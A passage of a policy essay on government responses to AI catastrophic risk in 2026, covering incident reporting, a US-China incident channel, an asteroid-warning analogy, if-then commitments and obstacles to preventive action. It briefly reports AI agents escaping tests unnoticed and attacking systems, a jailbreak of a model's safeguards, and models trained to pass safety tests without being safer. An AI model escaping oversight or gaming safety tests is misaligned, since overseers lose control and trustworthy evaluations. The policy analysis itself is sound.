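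In each of these cases, governments and the public depended on companies to tell them what had happened. Faster reporting rules would solve only part of this problem. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so it can't help while an agent's escape goes unnoticed.

Officials may also find it hard to decide how much these incidents should change their estimates of catastrophe. We would expect agents to break out of tests if people were losing control of AI, but we would also expect some escapes if companies were running many more agents, making mistakes and then fixing them. If an official who put the risk at 20% thinks the incidents are 1.5 times as likely in a future with a catastrophe as in one without, her estimate rises to 27%. If she thinks they are three times as likely, it rises to 43%. No data can settle which ratio is right, but asking two advisers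 for their ratios would at least show whether they disagree about the incidents or already disagreed about the risk beforehand.

Both of the main panels answered before these events, so an official who uses their figures now has to do her own updating.

On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. It said that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities, and two days later it began releasing a more restricted version. OpenAI had defined the level beforehand, but it also judged whether the model had reached it.

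### The federal inquiry, the accord and the channel with China

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Such investigations can end in civil penalties.

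The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, began the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, although the timing makes it look like a response to the summer's incidents. The agency is expected to demand information and seek testimony from executives, which could show officials what the companies knew and when. It is also expected to examine METR, whose measurements of AI abilities forecasters use. That could teach the government how outside testing works, but it might also make independent testers more cautious about what they publish.

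The day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls and outside auditors. When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding. An auditor might find a problem that a company had missed, but no official can use the accord to make the company fix it.

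The most direct response to the risk of a misunderstood incident was a plan by the United States and China to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI.

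Such a channel could be useful after an accident like the one at Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, notes that it is unclear how either government would then reassure the other. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu says the real questions are whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. If American officials count only harm that has already happened and Chinese officials count any escaped agent, Chinese officials could suspect a cover-up when the Americans don't report an escape.

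The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so it will be hard to tell later whether either side has broken it.

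Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules. The events of 2026 tested that expectation only mildly because the incidents did little visible harm, so a weak response doesn't prove that governments would fail to act after 50 deaths. But anyone who expected binding rules to follow the first clear warnings should now be slightly less confident.

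### The rule for asteroid 2024 YR4

Under a rule astronomers have agreed on, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which the United Nations recommended setting up, issues a formal warning when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

The rule came into use in January 2025 for 2024 YR4, an asteroid that astronomers then estimated to be 40 to 90 metres wide. IAWN's first notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of impact at 1.3% on 29 January. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 1% by 21 February and was 0.004% by 23 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) announced the all-clear the next day, 26 days after the first notice.

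When the asteroid's chance of impact passed 1%, officials only had to take specific, inexpensive steps. NASA notified other parts of the agency and of the US government (NASA, 2025), while IAWN sent the international notice and coordinated further observations. Soon after the first notice, IAWN's steering committee decided that IAWN would notify governments again if the chance rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1% (*20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*).

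The rise to 3.1% did not mean that the chance would keep rising. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, with Earth somewhere on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.1%. Once the line is so short that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero. Detlef Koschny, who chaired the group that plans international responses to asteroids, gave Scientific American the same explanation while the estimate was still climbing.

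A 1% threshold also produces many false alarms. If the calculations are right, about 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss. That is acceptable because a notice and some telescope time are a very small burden compared with an asteroid hitting a city without warning.

Such a rule is much easier to write for asteroids than for AI. Three centres in the United States and Europe calculate the chance of impact from the same observations and laws of motion, and they reached much the same answer for 2024 YR4. Different panels' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred. An asteroid impact is also a single event with a known date, while an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways on any day. Finally, observing an asteroid doesn't change its course, but a developer can train a model to do better on a safety test without making it safer.

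A developer may also lose a great deal of revenue if a test shows that its new model is too dangerous to sell, whereas no company loses customers when astronomers report a 3% chance of an asteroid impact. The table compares the asteroid with three of the year's AI cases.

| Warning | Response | Time between them | Was the trigger fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid's chance of impact passes 1% | International notice, 29 January 2025 | Two days after a calculation of 1.2% | Yes, by international agreement |
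| Report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | US export controls, 12 June 2026 | At most three days after the model's release | No published threshold |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Senate inquiry, September 2026 | About eight weeks | No |
| GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level | OpenAI limits access to cyber abilities | Announced together | Yes, by OpenAI |

A government could still copy part of the asteroid rule by requiring developers to tell three named agencies within two days of a model passing a certain test. It could do this without estimating the chance of catastrophe. Like the asteroid notice, the report would take so little effort that a false alarm would do little harm.

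### The forecast that a government will restrict a release

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

The June directive almost settled the question, but the institute did not count it because Anthropic had already released both models. It might have counted if the letter had arrived on 8 June, the day before the release. The timing made little difference to customers who lost access. The 50% is therefore not the chance that a government will interfere with a leading model, since one already has.

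Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily held back an earlier Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They thought the European Commission's new enforcement powers might lead to the first restriction. Those who expected a later one argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it, and that voluntary restraint makes official action unnecessary.

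OpenAI's decision in late September to delay its newest model over safety concerns fits the second view. If a company holds back a dangerous model, the government has nothing to restrict. A lack of official restrictions could therefore mean that models are safe, that companies are being careful or that regulators are doing nothing, so by itself it is a poor indicator of danger.

### Arguments for and against deciding in advance

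An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and the action that must follow if a model has it. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this partly frees governments from having to predict the future, because the action is triggered when a test finds the capability. A minister can decide what should happen when AI is able to attack a power grid without knowing whether that will be in 2027 or 2031.

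Deciding early also lets companies predict the response and plan a launch around a known test. In June, a rule could have required a small first step, such as asking government testers to check within 48 hours whether weaker models gave the same result. If the weaker models did, as Anthropic says, the government might not have needed to cut off access.

Anthropic and several other companies are drafting something similar for jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. They propose to score each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion. The company concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect. So far the proposal covers how developers should respond, and governments would still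 have to set their own thresholds for acting.

The first argument against if-then rules is that they can trigger too many false alarms. Suppose one new model in 20 is truly dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it would flag four or five dangerous ones and nine or ten safe ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a week of further testing, but if every alarm shuts down a product with millions of users, officials will probably stop trusting the test long before it catches a dangerous model.

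Governments can handle false alarms better by matching each response to the strength of the evidence, as astronomers do with their 1% and 10% thresholds. If governments instead raised a single threshold until the alarms stopped, they would also miss more of the dangerous models.

Rules can also change just when they would block a release. For example, a company might have a rule against releasing any model that completes more than half of 100 hacking tasks. Its new model completes 52, but engineers look again and decide that five of the tasks it solved were unrealistic. Removing those tasks brings the score to 47 out of 95, just under half, so the company can release the model. The engineers may be right about the five tasks, but nobody would have looked for them if the model had scored 40. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and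 that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They expect commercial pressure to outweigh voluntary restraint unless governments verify and enforce the commitments.

Governments face similar pressure. Disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can delay a response, as it has in climate negotiations. A minister who has promised to block a model may also find that her country's most valuable company owns it, or that a foreign rival has just released a similar one.

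A rule that could never change would be worse, because tests go out of date within months. A reasonable compromise is to let a regulator revise a threshold at any time but apply the new one only to models that developers have not yet tested. The company whose model scored 52 would then have to wait, but its complaint about the five tasks could still improve the test for everyone else.

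## Institutional obstacles to acting before harm occurs

Most official responses to the AI incidents of 2026 were slow or voluntary. Similarly, the UK ranked a pandemic among its worst risks for years but did not prepare for COVID-19. Better estimates alone would probably not have changed either outcome, because governments often fail to act on warnings they already have.

### What officials say gets in the way

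Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020 for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). The interviewees included civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society groups. All worked on AI or biotechnology policy, though not all dealt directly with catastrophic risk.

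Many doubted that governments were ready. In late 2019 a government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after 11 September. An AI policy writer was unsure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be.

The interviewees gave several reasons why institutions struggle to act before harm occurs. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies have trouble getting steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable events outside normal business. An international civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have to respond to member states' instructions, the news cycle and competition from other agencies for the same money. A former government researcher thought lawmakers just lacked time.

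Language is another problem. Finance ministries ask what "preparedness" means and what return it will bring, and health officials have no standard answer. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophe scares senior leaders, and that they might respond better to the phrase "tail end risk mitigation".

Nathan and Hyams distinguish neglect from conflicts of interest. Neglect can be easy to fix. One interviewee helped a congressional staffer change a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research even though the member of Congress had little interest in the subject. Military competition and election pressures are much harder to change because powerful people benefit from the existing arrangements.

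The interviews can't establish how common these views are, because they covered only sixteen people, some of them found through trusted contacts. The participants also identified no new obstacles at the level of individual officials, which is unsurprising because they were describing their own profession. Evidence from elections and experiments doesn't depend on what officials say about themselves.

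### Whether voters reward prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote for the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

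Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. The calculation has three steps:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%.
2. The spending averaged $670 million and the later damage $47 billion, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar.
3. The benefit continues in later terms, but interest and wear reduce its value by a factor of about 1.47 every four years. Adding up the later terms gives roughly $15.

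The statistical margin of error in the first step alone means the $15 figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $28. The figure is also an average for past projects, and the next project may do less good if the government has already chosen the most urgent ones. But even $3 of benefit per dollar would justify spending more.

Voters did not respond more strongly to spending just before an election, so short memories don't explain the pattern. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Preventing an AI-enabled attack would be even less likely to win votes, since nobody receives a payment when an attack is prevented.

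*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that a lack of electoral reward doesn't prove a lack of public support. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would prioritise disaster prevention and 20% would prioritise relief. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Increasing prevention spending won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as increasing relief spending.

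The two findings are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey described exactly what each governor had done, which few voters know in a real election. A study described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) similarly concluded that people oppose preparedness spending because of missing information and misconceptions, rather than a lack of personal experience of disasters.

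Politicians may also misjudge their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the American public is as interested in preparedness as in relief. Legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's summary of that work, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

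Publicising preventive work is therefore a promising remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Gilens and colleagues found that voters had approved nine of the 11 prevention measures (82%) that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster. Support for dams also may not carry over to AI rules, which can delay products that voters want to use.

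### Risks that no department owns

Governments can neglect a risk because it falls outside every department's normal work. Mengesha and colleagues write that the UK's classified risk assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The likelihood limit would not exclude AI, since even the superforecasters' 0.01% estimate from 2022 works out at about 1 in 80,000 a year. The time limit matters more, because an official who expects the danger in 2029 has no reason to add it to the assessment in 2026.

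The usual remedy is to make one department responsible for a risk. This wasn't enough in the UK, where the health department was responsible for pandemic planning before Covid-19. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead preparations for emergencies that affect the whole country, instead of leaving them to a single department.

The search for near-Earth asteroids is a better precedent. In 1998 Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90% of those wider than a kilometre, and it did so only slightly late. In 2005 Congress set the same target for asteroids wider than 140 metres, with a deadline of 2020. NASA had found fewer than half of them by then, partly because money for a dedicated space telescope came late. NASA had clear responsibility and a measurable task in both cases, but the harder task also needed a larger budget.

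For AI, a named owner's task could be to rehearse shutting down a runaway model every year and report how long it took. "Coordinate AI risk across government" would be a much worse task because nobody could tell whether the owner had failed.

### Short budgets and standing funds

Annual budgets make prevention easy to postpone. In the three years before the 2000 election, the US government spent $1.59 per person on disaster preparedness, excluding firefighting. Before the 2004 election it spent $0.53, although earthquakes and hurricanes hadn't become less dangerous. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism.

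Spending rules can also hinder action before harm occurs. Until 1995, US communities received federal money to reduce future damage mainly after they had suffered a disaster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then made the money available to places without a recent disaster too.

A standing fund protects money from these shifts, but only if it continues to be funded. The Netherlands has a dedicated fund for flood protection and freshwater, which lets planners commit to projects that take decades, although the fund has not prevented delays or rising costs. The United States has had a Public Health Emergency Fund since the 1980s, but Congress stopped paying into it, and it held less than $100,000 when the Zika virus arrived in 2016.

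Money in a standing fund for AI emergencies can't go to hospitals, which a later government may have good reasons to prefer. A small fund for testing and emergency response is easier to defend than a large one for a danger that experts disagree about.

### Information held by companies

In 2026 governments learned about most AI incidents from the companies involved. Regulators in older industries have had similar trouble. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, so the cars passed. Researchers exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road.

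An AI regulator should probably run some tests that the developer hasn't seen, under conditions close to ordinary use. It also needs information from the developer's employees, who may know about a problem before any outside tester does. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Even with these measures, officials may still not understand what they find, and giving outsiders more access increases the chance that someone leaks or steals a model.

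### Competition between companies and countries

Competition can stop companies from taking precautions that all of them would prefer. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to test a model for three months or release it at once. The table gives one company's profit in millions of pounds.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50 | 20 |
| Company releases at once | 70 | 40 |

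Whatever the rival does, the company earns £20 million more by releasing at once. Each company therefore does so and earns £40 million, although each would have earned £50 million if both had tested. A £25 million penalty for skipping the tests would make testing more profitable, but a £1 million penalty would be too small to change the decision. The example also leaves out the harm to everyone else. Saeri and colleagues point out that these people are more exposed to the risks than the developers are.

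Countries face the same problem, but there is no government above them to impose the penalty. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees warned that strict rules in one place might encourage businesses to move. Another said that politicians will put their own citizens first in a crisis, whatever agreements they have signed.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But companies could make substitutes for the chemicals, and governments could measure what factories produced. An agreement on AI would be harder to check, and a country that gave up its most capable model might have nothing as useful to replace it.

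### How officials read probabilities and evidence

Officials may also misjudge the estimates they receive. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

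| Officials' estimate | Share of statements that were true | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 33 points |
| 10% | 32% | 22 points |

The officials were too certain both when they thought a statement was true and when they thought it was false, but especially when they thought it was true. An official with this bias may be too quick to believe a false warning and too quick to dismiss a danger she considers unlikely. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

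These were quick survey answers, so they show officials' intuitions rather than how they would judge a real threat after weeks of analysis. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not confident enough.

In survey experiments, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. But when they had to produce the numbers themselves, they became more overconfident. Ministers may therefore do better to get estimates from trained forecasters than to produce their own.

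Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how people change their minds when they see new evidence. At World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, they asked officials, aid staff and researchers how well various development programmes worked, showed them study results and asked again. If the participants had followed Bayes' rule, they would have moved from their old estimate towards the new result by the fraction

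*k* = *v*₀ / (*v*₀ + *v*₁)

where *v*₀ is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old estimate and *v*₁ is the variance of the new result. Suppose an official thinks a safeguard prevents 10% of attacks, and a study says 30%. If the two are equally uncertain, *k* is 1/2 and she should move to 20%. If the study's variance is four times as large, *k* is 1/5 and she should move only to 14%.

Participants paid too little attention to this difference and changed their views more in response to good news than to bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Researchers' biases were not significantly smaller than officials'. In AI policy, the same biases could lead a minister to trust one promising test of a safeguard too much.

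People took more account of precision when they saw the number of people studied instead of a confidence interval. A briefing on the Delphi study could likewise mention that only 34 experts rated environmental harm, although that number wouldn't show whether they were right.

Officials want evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues measured how much Brazilian municipal policymakers would pay to learn research findings. In a second experiment, they told mayors about research on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Vivalt and Coville cite the work as showing that policymakers value such evidence. But a reminder letter is cheap and shows results within months, so officials' willingness to try one is weak evidence that they would restrict a valuable technology.

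### Forecasting units and duties to respond

A government can employ forecasters and measure their accuracy. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compares analysts' written reports with a prediction market, in which participants trade on what will happen. Other experienced analysts read the reports and converted the wording into probabilities. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth, which is like giving an event that happened a 71% chance instead of 60%. Some of the difference may come from vague writing, which a government could fix by asking analysts to state a number.

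Checking forecasts against outcomes may also help forecasters improve, though independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Britain's independent Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the government's economic forecasts since 2010, was too optimistic about productivity for years. It publishes its errors, so ministers and voters can allow for them. An AI unit could do the same with its forecasts of AI test scores and cybercrime losses, but none of these forecasters has a useful record on rare catastrophes.

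Officials can still ignore a good forecast. One remedy is to require them by law to respond to expert warnings. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the UK's independent Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament every year and the government must reply. The UK met its first three limits on emissions, although an economic slump made the early ones easier. The committee has also warned repeatedly that the country is poorly prepared for the effects of climate change, and it remains so after years of formal replies.

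Governments can take decades to act on a warning. US safety investigators began recommending automatic train control after a collision in 1969, but Congress did not require it until 2008, a month after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

A duty to respond works best when it has a measurable target. The EU could start by requiring the Commission to answer every qualified alert from its scientific panel within 30 days, and to publish its reasons if it decides not to investigate. This would make the panel's warnings harder to ignore, though the Commission would still be free to disagree with them.

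### When delay is a proper check

Some of these obstacles protect people from bad decisions. It is a finance ministry's job to ask what preparedness will achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public reasons also applies here, because people who lose money or freedom to a rule are entitled to know why. Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees distrusted grand new systems designed from the top, and some thought policymakers already deferred too much to technical experts. One worried about policy "shaped by the lived experiences of a few".

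Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a precaution was worthwhile. Many computers in the 1990s stored years as two digits, and engineers feared failures when 1999 became 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Defenders of the spending say the repairs worked, while critics point out that countries such as Italy did much less and also had few problems. The defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Nobody can know for certain what would have happened without the repairs, and the same dispute would follow if governments imposed costly AI rules and no catastrophe occurred.

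Early action can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that had killed one soldier. No pandemic followed, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of a paralysing nerve disorder for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. For AI, the equivalent is to prepare the legal power and the technical means to withdraw a model, but use them only when tests or incidents give a specific reason to do so.

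A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, offers some protection against mistakes, but companies that come to rely on a temporary measure have a reason to lobby for its renewal. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave ministers sweeping powers, and most of its temporary provisions expired after two years. But the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 as a three-year programme and has extended it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2027.

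AI developers would more often lobby for a safety rule to lapse, and two years without an incident would give them an easy argument. Such a period is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, so legislators would need better evidence when voting on renewal. They could require the regulator to report before each vote what the rule had cost, which dangerous models it had caught and which safe ones it had delayed.
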